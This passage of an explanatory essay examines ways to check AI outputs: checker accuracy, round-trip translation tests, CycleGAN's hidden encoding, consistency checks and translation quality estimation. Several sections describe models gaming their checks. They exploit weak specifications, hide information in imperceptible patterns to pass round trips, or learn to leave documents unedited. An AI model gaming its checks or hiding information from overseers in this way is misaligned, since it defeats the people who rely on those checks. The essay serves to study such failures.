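| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.1% | 55% |
| Share of rejections that are false alarms | 73% | 83% | 0.5% |

The good checker cuts the error rate from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, and the weaker one cuts it to about 1 percent. Neither can make a bad translator reliable. At the Somali error rate, more than half of the accepted outputs are still wrong, even though the checker is as good as before.

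A vendor's claim that a checker is "95 percent accurate" is little evidence that it catches bad outputs. The good checker in this example judges 95 percent of outputs correctly, but a checker that accepted everything would judge 98 percent correctly while missing every bad output.

Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A reviewer of the rejected outputs will quickly find that about three quarters are fine, and may be tempted to make the checker more lenient. To find misses, the reviewer would have to check a sample of accepted outputs with a more reliable method. With 20 errors among 9,330 accepted outputs, a random sample of 500 would contain only about one on average.

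### Why optimizing against a checker makes it worse

These figures assume that the system's errors are independent of the checker. This assumption no longer holds once developers use the checker to choose outputs or train the system.

Suppose a text is so hard that every translation the model attempts is wrong, and the checker has a 10 percent chance of missing the error each time. If the model tries once, the bad translation has a 10 percent chance of getting through. If the software keeps asking for new attempts until the checker accepts one, up to a limit of 20, the chance is

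1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

if the misses are independent. The checker is no worse at judging a single attempt, but the software gives it 20 chances to make a mistake. An exact or nearly exact checker holds up much better. If a program submitted 20 wrong matrix products, and Freivalds' test gave each one twenty fresh rounds, the chance of accepting any of them would be at most about 1 in 50,000.

Training a model to pass a checker can remove the errors the checker catches and leave the ones it misses. Suppose 2 percent of a model's outputs are wrong. Of all outputs, 1.8 percent contain errors the checker always catches, such as a missing sentence, and 0.2 percent contain errors it never catches, such as a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning. The checker therefore catches 90 percent of errors. The developer then trains the model to produce outputs the checker accepts, and the errors it catches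 disappear. The model has improved, since only 0.2 percent of its outputs are now wrong, but the checker misses all of the remaining errors and no longer adds any protection.

The result can also be worse than before. Training rewards a smooth mistranslation as much as a correct translation, because the checker accepts both. If smooth mistranslations are easier to produce, the model may learn to make more of them. The 90 percent figure came from the errors the model used to make, so the developer can't assume it applies to the new ones.

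An exact checker avoids this problem only if its specification is right. Models trained to write verified programs have learned to exploit weak specifications instead of doing what was intended. Lim and colleagues describe how Anthropic and Theorem tried to guard against a similar exploit. Claude could have made a library's crash test pass by changing the library to do almost nothing, so the developers penalized patches, rewarded proofs of which inputs each patch affected, and audited every change.

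A developer can watch for these effects by keeping a second, different checker out of training and selection. If the pass rate rises on the first checker but not on the second, the model is probably learning to satisfy the first checker rather than to do its task better.

### Is checking usually easier than producing?

The case for relying on checkable outputs is strongest if most work is easier to check than to do. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether it is.

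Paul Christiano thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in practically every field of research and development. Jan Leike takes a similar view in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, with the example of a language model that writes a whole code base. People are bad at finding bugs, so they would struggle to evaluate the code alone. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

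John Wentworth disagrees, and considers this a central difference between his view and Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than the usual slogan.

The two versions of the claim have different consequences for safety. Checking a Vietnamese leaflet may be easier than writing it, but a nurse who doesn't read Vietnamese still can't check it. The hospital needs somebody available who can check the leaflet well enough.

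Supporters often cite puzzles such as Sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short proof makes every yes answer easy to check. Using these problems as evidence is partly circular, since NP includes only problems with that property, and it doesn't show how many of the things people want from AI belong to NP.

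Some outputs are harder to check than to produce. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Supporters of checkability can reply that a checker doesn't have to judge every possible program, because it can reject any program it can't verify and request a simpler one.

That reply works if a simple answer exists and is good enough. In effect, it means accepting many more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. This has no downside for a program that only has to stop, but it might mean rejecting the most valuable advice from a system that knows more than its users.

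Another objection is that people may struggle to specify what they want. A company that orders software from a contractor may find it as hard to describe its wishes in formal language as to write the software, and it may not have worked out what those wishes are. Similarly, a customer buying a refrigerator can easily check the price and size, but will find it harder to know which features will matter in five years and how to compare them.

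Events in 2026 partly support both sides. AI has made it much easier to prove that software meets a specification, and computers can check the proofs with little human help, which fits Christiano's view. But Lim and colleagues conclude that the difficulty has shifted from proving something to deciding what to prove, which is close to Wentworth's concern.

In Leike's example, a person can confirm each bug that the model points out. This reduces the number of bugs that people miss, but it doesn't show how many the model failed to mention.

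Checkability also affects which tasks AI becomes good at. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will be much better at tasks whose answers are easy to verify. If so, progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence that a model's business advice has improved as much, and mistakes in that advice will be harder to catch.

### From proofs to strategic advice

The answer to this dispute depends on the task. The table orders five kinds of output roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

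| Output | How someone can check it | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker verifies every step | A statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Code with tests | A computer runs the tests | Bugs on inputs or in situations the tests don't cover |
| Translation | A bilingual reader compares two texts | Subtle changes of meaning, or anything at all if no such reader is available |
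| Summary | A reader compares it with the source | Important omissions |
| Strategic advice | Experts examine the facts and reasoning | A bad recommendation with a convincing argument |

Tests give clear results, but they are only examples of how the code should behave. Logic bugs are especially hard to catch this way because they break rules the software is supposed to follow but its developers may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures automated tools look for. An online shop that lets a customer use the same voucher twice doesn't crash, and its tests will catch the mistake only if somebody thought to write one for it.

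Strategic advice is among the hardest outputs to check. If an assistant recommends that two companies merge, a reviewer can check its figures and look for gaps in its argument. But the results of the merger may take years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened without it. As with the medical risk score, a single outcome can't show whether the advice was good, and there are too few similar mergers to measure the assistant's error rate.

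A summary is easier to check because the source is available, so a reader can see whether it supports each sentence. Finding what the summary left out is harder, since the reader has to read the whole source and decide what was important, which is most of the work of writing a summary.

In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that ordinary documents will increasingly come with a checklist showing that several language models have verified their facts, logic and readability. This could make outputs in the lower half of the table much easier to check. But these models miss some errors and flag some text that is correct, and a writer who revises a document until it passes every check is selecting for text that passes, which can include errors the models miss.

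Translation is between the outputs that are easy to check and those that are hard to check, mainly because checking it depends so much on who is available. A nurse who can't read Vietnamese can have a machine translate the Vietnamese text back into English and compare the result with the original.

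## Round-trip checks

Translating the Vietnamese leaflet back into English is an example of a round-trip check. If x is the original text, f the translator and g a translator that works in the other direction, the check accepts the output f(x) when

similarity(x, g(f(x))) ≥ t

where t is a threshold that the user chooses. The check needs no correct translation to compare against, so a hospital could run it on every leaflet.

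However, g is usually another machine translator with its own faults. The result of the check depends on both f and g, so a good translation can fail and a bad one can pass.

### How good translations fail and bad ones pass

Sometimes the error comes from the back-translation. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave the online translator Babelfish the sentence "Select this link to look at our home page". The Italian translation was acceptable, apart from a possible gender error, but it came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". A commenter under *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* got a similar result in 2026, when Google Translate produced an acceptable French version of "Are you a large language model?" but translated it back as a question about a "tall language model".

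Both cases are false alarms. If g garbles one good translation in ten, the check will reject about a tenth of good translations, however good f is. This makes the check least useful for languages such as Somali, where machine translation is likely to be poor in both directions.

The two directions can also share an error. Suppose the training data for both wrongly pair "twice a day" with the Vietnamese for "every two days". The Vietnamese leaflet then reads "every two days", but the back-translation reads "twice a day". The nurse approves the leaflet, and the parents give the child a quarter of the intended amount of medicine. A shared error is more likely when the same model does both translations.

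Round-trip checks can also miss errors when a translator copies words instead of translating them. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as the meaningless "melharuco para o tat", turning "tit" into the name of a bird and leaving "tat" as it was, but the whole phrase came back perfectly. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which copying reverses the ranking of two English-to-German systems. One system left "reclassified" and "Biotech" in English, so both words came back unchanged. The better system translated "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", which came back as "Biotechnology" and lost points for not matching. In the extreme case, a "translator" that returns the English text unchanged gets a perfect score.

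A round-trip check can mislead when the target language lacks a distinction that the source makes. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a correct Turkish translation of "He is a nurse" may come back as "She is a nurse" and raise a false alarm. "She is a nurse" may come back intact, but only because the translator guessed the pronoun. *SemMT* (2020) describes the same problem with number, since Chinese and Japanese nouns are the same in the singular and the plural.

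A back-translator can restore text that the translation left out. Moon, Cho and Park (2020) suggest in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* that "Kim Jong Un" might become "Kim" in the translation and "Kim Jong Un" again on the way back. A model that has seen many discharge leaflets could similarly restore a missing warning because such leaflets usually contain it. A better back-translator causes fewer false alarms but may therefore hide more omissions.

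### Does the score track translation quality?

Passing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good translation. The check could still be useful if good translations usually scored higher than bad ones, but researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether they do.

Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online translation systems. He scored the forward translations by their overlap with human translations, and the round trips by their overlap with the original texts. With BLEU, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. With the F-score, another overlap measure, it was 0.61. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

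In another experiment, he compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, with three hard ones. The forward scores were clearly higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

Somers thought this happened because these systems translated word by word when they couldn't analyze a sentence. Translating back the same way restores most of the original words, even if the sentence in between is nonsense. One sentence about a court acquittal came back unreadable but still contained about two thirds of its original words. He concluded that the method was good for "absolutely nothing", but acknowledged that human ratings might have given a different result.

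Zhuo and colleagues later traced much of the problem to copying. They built older-style statistical systems for translating between English and German, Czech or French. When the systems copied unknown words into their output, the correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU scores ranged from −0.90 to −1.00. When the systems dropped those words instead, it ranged from 0.99 to 1.00. Rank correlations also rose, but by less. The neural system they examined copied about half as often as the statistical ones, and it mostly copied names that are the same in both languages.

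These are all correlations between automatic scores. For a nurse, it matters more whether round-trip scores agree with people's judgments.

*The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation* (Aiken and Park, 2010) reports a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings. In its experiment, a person and Google Translate each translated ten English passages into Korean, and Google Translate then translated both Korean versions back into English. One English speaker rated the results, but nobody rated Google's Korean, so the experiment did not directly test whether a round trip reflects the quality of the translation it is supposed to check. The correlation may partly reflect that the same passages were hard for Google Translate to translate out of Korean both times.

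Moon and colleagues used much better data, the human ratings from the 2019 WMT translation competition. They also replaced word overlap with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context, so a paraphrase no longer counts as an error. The table gives average correlations with human judgment across seven language pairs into English and eight out of it. The method in the last row is included for comparison, because it requires a human translation of every text.

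| Method | Whole systems, into English | Whole systems, out of English | Single sentences, into English | Single sentences, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, word overlap | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Round trip, BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Word overlap with a human translation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

With BERTScore, round trips ranked whole systems fairly well on average, and better than the earlier methods that needed no human translation. But the correlation was 0.95 for 22 English-to-German systems and only 0.07 for 12 English-to-Chinese systems. It also tended to fall when the comparison included only the best systems. The choice of back-translator usually mattered little, though the weakest of the eight tested lowered the English-to-German correlation to 0.79.

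Results for single sentences were much weaker. These correlations use a different formula, based on pairs of translations of the same sentence. A value of 0.27 means that the check matched people's judgment of which translation was better in roughly 63 percent of pairs, and 0.12 means 56 percent, when guessing would give 50. Even scores based on a human translation did poorly, so judging single sentences is hard for any automatic method. These weaker results are more relevant to the nurse, who has to approve one leaflet rather than rank translation systems.

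*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The comparison covers only six model versions, so 0.94 means that the two rankings differed only by one swapped pair of neighbors. LMArena's users also rate ordinary answers in many languages, not translations. The result suggests that round trips measure general language ability well, but it doesn't show how often a bad translation passes the check.

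The same researchers built a harder test, in which each English text is translated through four other languages and back into English. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scores the result, starting from 100 and deducting 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one. A text passes with at least 80 points. On three routes through widely used languages, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97 percent of the time. On two routes that included languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Guarani, it passed 59 percent of the time, and 16 of the 22 models passed less than 10 percent of the time.

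Skorobogat and colleagues also tried 60 sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and similar traps, to see whether the classic failures still make the check unreliable. The models ranked in nearly the same order as before, and the researchers concluded that the method is robust. They report that current models, when told to translate faithfully, tend to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it over, which would help errors survive the return trip. However, the matching rankings are weak evidence of robustness, because both came from round trips and would still match if the check missed the same kinds of errors in both sets.

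The check is more reliable if the model translates back in a separate request with no context, so that it can't repeat the original from earlier in the conversation. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of 29 languages, does this. Zhuo and colleagues combine estimates from several translation systems to expose one that relies on copying. A hospital could use another company's model to translate back, which would make shared errors less likely. If the check failed, the hospital would still have to work out which translation was wrong, and *M-GATE* acknowledges that its own scores mix the quality of both directions.

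### Training a model to pass

Developers can also use the round trip as a training signal, by rewarding f and g whenever g recovers the original. This needs no examples of correct translations, but it also rewards the two models for developing a private code that g can decode.

The clearest demonstration comes from images. CycleGAN is a method for training two neural networks, such as one that turns aerial photographs into street maps and another that turns maps into photographs. The developers don't have to supply matching pairs. They train the networks to meet two conditions: the outputs must look like real maps and real photographs, and each image must survive a round trip. The penalty for failing the round trip is

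‖g(f(x)) − x‖ + ‖f(g(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars measure the difference between two images.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained such a pair on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The photographs came back almost perfectly, with details that the maps didn't seem to contain. In one case, a white roof with black dots became a plain gray area on the map, yet every dot reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

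The first network had learned to hide the missing details in the map as a faint pattern of tiny variations in brightness, and the second had learned to recover them from it. Chu and colleagues made the pattern visible by increasing the contrast. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, ruined the reconstruction. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also ruined it.

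The researchers also used this channel themselves, making imperceptible changes to a map of one place so that the second network turned it into a photograph of another. This worked with virtually any map and target photograph. The second network had become more sensitive to such changes during training, which made the hidden pattern easier to use.

Chu and colleagues explain that the training task was impossible with an ordinary map, because many photographs correspond to the same one. Those photographs differ only in details the map doesn't show, such as the color of a roof or the position of a tree. The networks could pass the round trip only by encoding those details in the map in a way that didn't make it look wrong.

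A translator trained this way might hide information in its choice of synonyms or punctuation. Suppose it used an unusual Turkish word order whenever the English pronoun was "he", but not when it was "she". The back-translator could then recover the right pronoun every time, while a Turkish reader would notice only that some sentences were slightly odd. These studies did not observe this in translators, though leaving words untranslated is a cruder version of the same method.

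The photographs also suggest a way to detect the problem. An independent back-translator wouldn't have learned the private code, and small changes that preserve the output's meaning should destroy the code without affecting a faithful translation. JPEG compression destroyed the code in the maps. For text, a different model could reword the translation before it is translated back.

### Code and formal mathematics

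The same check works for any task that has an opposite. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) applies it to programming. A language model describes a piece of code in words, then writes new code using only the description and the rest of the file. The check passes if the new code does the same thing as the original.

Round trips are easier to check for code than for translation because a computer can run the original and the rebuilt code on the same inputs, whereas comparing two English texts takes judgment. Suppose a function returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. If the model describes it only as "returns the average of a list", code rebuilt from that description may crash on an empty list, and a test with an empty list would reveal the omission.

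Round-trip checks share some of the weaknesses of translation checks. A description that quotes the code line by line would pass, although it explains nothing. An experienced programmer, or a model that has learned the same habits, might fill in the missing rule about empty lists, so an incomplete description could also pass. If the original function is wrong, a faithful description will reproduce the mistake and pass.

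In formal mathematics, a round trip might help check whether a Lean statement means what its author intended. A model could translate the statement back into English for the mathematician to read. But the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero might come back as "There are no natural numbers a, b and c such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3". A mathematician who counts natural numbers from 1 would see nothing wrong with that sentence.

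Starting from Lean allows a more exact comparison. One model translates a formal statement into English, another translates it back into Lean, and Lean checks a proof that the two formal statements are equivalent. However, any two true statements are logically equivalent. Once somebody has proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, they can easily prove that the theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The check is therefore informative only if it restricts the proof to simple steps, such as renaming variables or rearranging terms. With that restriction, it will reject some faithful translations whose equivalence is harder to prove.

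### Repeated edits to a document

Round trips can also measure how much damage a model does over a long series of delegated jobs. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of editing instructions in which the second edit reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into a single file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original document.

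They used a separate program for each field to compare documents. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and scores them separately. It treats 200 grams of butter and 0.2 kilograms as the same, but changing 200 grams to 800 lowers the score sharply. General similarity measures were much worse at this. Even GPT-5.4's judgments of how similar two documents were accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these scores. *M-GATE*, by contrast, relies on language models to compare single English sentences and finds that they do so reliably. Whether two texts are close enough may therefore be much harder to judge for long documents full of quantities than for single sentences.

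The researchers then ran ten round trips in a row (20 edits), each edit in a fresh session. The table gives the average scores for some of the 19 models, where 100 means the document came back intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
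| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Performance after a single round trip predicted the final result poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started almost level, but Kimi K2.5 finished 16 points ahead.

The damage was also uneven. The strong models changed almost nothing in most round trips, but occasionally a document lost 10 points or more in a single one. These sudden failures made up about 80 percent of the total loss. A person who spot-checked a few edits could easily see only good ones. The type of document mattered too. Of the 19 models, 17 got through all 20 edits to Python code with a score of at least 98, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this in only 11 of the 52 fields.

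These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and only 16 months of progress separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.4, so newer models probably do better.

A model that ignored every instruction would have scored 100, just as a translator that copies its input does. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had at least partly attempted 94 percent of them. But the models only partly completed about 17 percent of all edits, and a partial edit is usually easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The scores also don't measure how well a model carried out an edit, because a clumsy edit may be as easy to reverse as a good one.

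Laban and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on these tasks, but warn that a model might learn to leave documents unedited, or to keep a copy of the original in its output to make reconstruction easier. They propose rewarding models for both following the instruction and preserving the content.

### Why a summary has no inverse

Round-trip checks don't help with summaries, because a good summary leaves things out. Suppose two patients' records differ only in what the patients ate for breakfast, and both have the correct summary "Recovered well, home on Friday". Then f(x₁) = f(x₂), so g receives the same text in both cases and can restore at most one of the records. If 1,000 records share ten summaries, no g, however capable, can restore more than ten of the records.

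A summary could pass a strict round-trip check only by keeping nearly everything or by hiding the rest in its text, as CycleGAN hid image details in its maps. Training a summarizer on this check would therefore reward it for keeping or hiding details rather than for selecting the important ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because a summary that lists what someone ate for breakfast each day might allow a closer reconstruction of the original than one that mentions only their dangerous allergy.

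Storing the lost information openly can make the round trip reversible. Laban and colleagues did this for edits that would otherwise be impossible to undo. When a model had to reorder the sections of a document, for example, it also had to write the original order to a separate file. Chu and colleagues similarly proposed adding a channel to images to hold the details that a map can't show. A summarizer could save everything it left out in a second file. The round trip would then show whether the two files together contained the whole record, but not whether the allergy was in the right file.

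Starting the round trip from the summary avoids the problem of lost information. One model expands a short summary s into a full record, another summarizes that record, and the check compares the result with s. Unlike in the usual order, the result can match the starting text exactly even though many records share a summary. But this tests the summarizer on invented records, which may be tidier than real ones and state the important points more prominently. To check the summary of a real patient's record, somebody still has to compare it with that record.

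## Consistency checks and comparison with the source

In a source check, software does part of the work of comparing a summary with its source by testing whether the source supports each sentence. Consistency checks don't need the source, because they test whether a model's answers to related inputs contradict each other.

### Changing the input

If "I live on campus with smart people" becomes "I live on campus with tall people", a good translation should change by about one word. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) used this expectation to test Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing translator. Google Translate translated the first sentence correctly into Chinese, but its translation of the second meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

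Their method has four steps:

1. A language model replaces one noun or adjective in a sentence with other words that fit the context, which gives a list of similar sentences.
2. The translator under test translates the original and all the variants.
3. A parser turns each translation into a tree that shows how its words form phrases.
4. The software reports a possible error if a variant's tree differs from the original's by more than a set amount.

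The trees prevent some false alarms. "On Friday, we went to the movies" and "We went to the movies on Friday" look very different letter by letter, but they contain the same phrases.

The researchers tested 200 English sentences and found 64 sets of faulty translations by Google and 70 by Bing. About 70 percent of the reports contained a real error, and the rest were false alarms. One translation dropped the words "It is believed in the field that", which presented an opinion about Amazon as fact. Today's translators probably make fewer errors of this kind. *SemMT*'s round trips are a similar type of test, and *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) lists several others, including one that tries to repair the errors it finds.

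He and colleagues also describe an error that their test could easily miss. The Zurich Zoo's website said in German that children up to 15 get in free on their birthday if they show ID. Google Translate left out "on their birthday", and the zoo refused free entry to a 14-year-old who had come on another day. If a translator drops the same phrase from every variant of the sentence, all the trees match and the software reports nothing.

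### Asking the same question several times

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question will often give a different answer each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this to detect hallucinations without any outside source. The software generates several more responses to the same request with the same model, then measures how well they agree with each sentence of the first one. According to *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), different versions compare the responses' word sequences, their meanings, or the answers they give to questions about the text. The best version uses a language model to make the comparison, which takes a lot of computing. The test covered only 238 texts by GPT-3, most of them about individual people.

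Comparing responses is hard because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) therefore measures how much responses disagree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use this to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, or "KRAS G12D", depending only on chance.

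The software first samples about ten answers to a question. It then puts two answers in the same cluster if each one entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Another language model judges the entailment. Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and computes

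semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of cluster c and the sum covers all the clusters. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of the sampled answers in each cluster works about as well.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven mean one thing and three another, it is −0.7 × log 0.7 − 0.3 × log 0.3, or about 0.61 with natural logarithms. Ten different meanings give about 2.30. The user chooses how high the entropy must be before the software flags the answer.

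Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it rated the wrong one as less certain 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for entropy based on exact wording. It also produced false alarms. For example, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software counted these as different meanings because the full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date.

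The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, as the researchers point out. If a translator always mistranslates "twice a day" in the same way, all ten translations will contain the mistake and the entropy will be 0.

Their tests also made confabulation more likely than it is in translation or summarizing, because the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers. Models that had those passages made too few mistakes to study. A model that translates or summarizes always has its source text, so a larger share of its errors may be errors that it repeats.

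### Logical rules when nobody knows the answer

Consistency checks can find errors even in systems that know more than their users. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe the general rule for a model f as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is a relation that must hold between the right answers when P holds. Suppose a forecaster gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup but only a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so we can tell that at least one of these forecasts is wrong without knowing the result, although we can't tell which from the rule alone.

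Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet Leela's ratings of the original and the changed board differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In a position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, but this fell to 0 after the move Leela had recommended.

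Making the program stronger by giving it eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Serious failures were also rare enough that random testing could miss them. A search that targeted inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many.

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 related questions about future events. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answers strongly violated each rule, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

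| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move only in a possible direction (a world record for 100 meters can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chances of two events obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

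These are old models, and GPT-4 was already much more consistent than GPT-3.5 on every rule except the last.

The researchers also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, and of Bayes' rule from 58.8 to 68.6 percent. These increases may be due to chance, since the last figure comes from only 51 sets of questions. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that improves on one consistency check has become more consistent in general.

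In a legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real criminal records. The researchers then made each record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was made worse. The same method could test a medical risk score, whose errors are otherwise hard to see in a single patient. If a patient's predicted stroke risk falls when only the blood pressure is raised, the score probably has a flaw.

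### What consistency can prove

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers don't rule out errors that the model makes every time. A forecaster that answers "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question gives useless forecasts, yet it obeys three of the four rules in the table perfectly. Its chances for an event and its opposite add up to 1, rewording a question doesn't change its answer, and both sides of Bayes' rule equal 0.25.

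Violating a consistency rule proves an error only if the rule always holds. The test by He and colleagues raises false alarms because two correct translations can have different structures.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) distinguishes errors that produce a contradiction from errors that don't. The model is shown two opposite statements separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If it accepts both, one of its answers must be wrong, and software can detect this without doing any arithmetic. If it accepts only the false statement, its answers are consistent, and the check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

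In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true statement. The check proves these 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. A system trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the check will miss nearly all its remaining errors.

### Comparing a translation with its source

Comparison with the source can catch errors that a translator makes every time. Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is from the source and the translation, without a human translation to compare against. The WMT competition tests both quality estimation systems and systems that use a human translation.

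*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of translations in 16 language pairs. The table covers the 14 pairs that had human reference translations. The figures are roughly the share of comparisons in which the checker agreed with the raters, first on which of two translation systems was better and then on which of two translations of the same text was better.

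| Checker | What it sees | Whole systems | Single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| COMETKiwi, a model trained for quality estimation | Source and translation | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| YiSi-1, a measure of similar meaning | Human translation and machine translation | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Control model | Translation only | 0.57 | 0.49 |

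General language models were good at ranking whole systems but poor at judging single texts, and the nurse needs a single text judged. More troubling, the control model judged single texts as well as GPT-4.1 did without seeing the source, so it couldn't have checked whether a translation was faithful. Much of the agreement on single texts may therefore come from how well a translation reads. Lavie and colleagues report that, on special test sets, checkers showed a related weakness by giving good scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

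These results may be worse than usual because the organizers chose long, difficult texts. They were surprised that simple measures based on a human translation beat the trained checkers on single texts, and could not fully explain why.

They also tested whether checkers could find catastrophic translations, which the human raters had scored below 10 out of 100. The next table gives each checker's F1 score (out of 100), which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of catastrophic translations it catches.

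| Checker | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 24 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 23 | 15 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 14 | 13 |
| Control model that sees only the English source | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 13 |

Claude scored 77 for Egyptian Arabic, just one point more than the control model, which saw no translations. Catastrophic failures were so common in that language that a checker could score well by flagging nearly everything. In Russian they were rare, and even the two human raters rarely agreed on which translations had them. All these scores are also somewhat inflated, because the organizers chose the best threshold for each checker after seeing the results.

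In Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, many failures were texts in the wrong language, dialect or script. For instance, a translation into Serbian might use Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic. The maker of a dedicated translator can catch this kind of error with a few lines of ordinary code.

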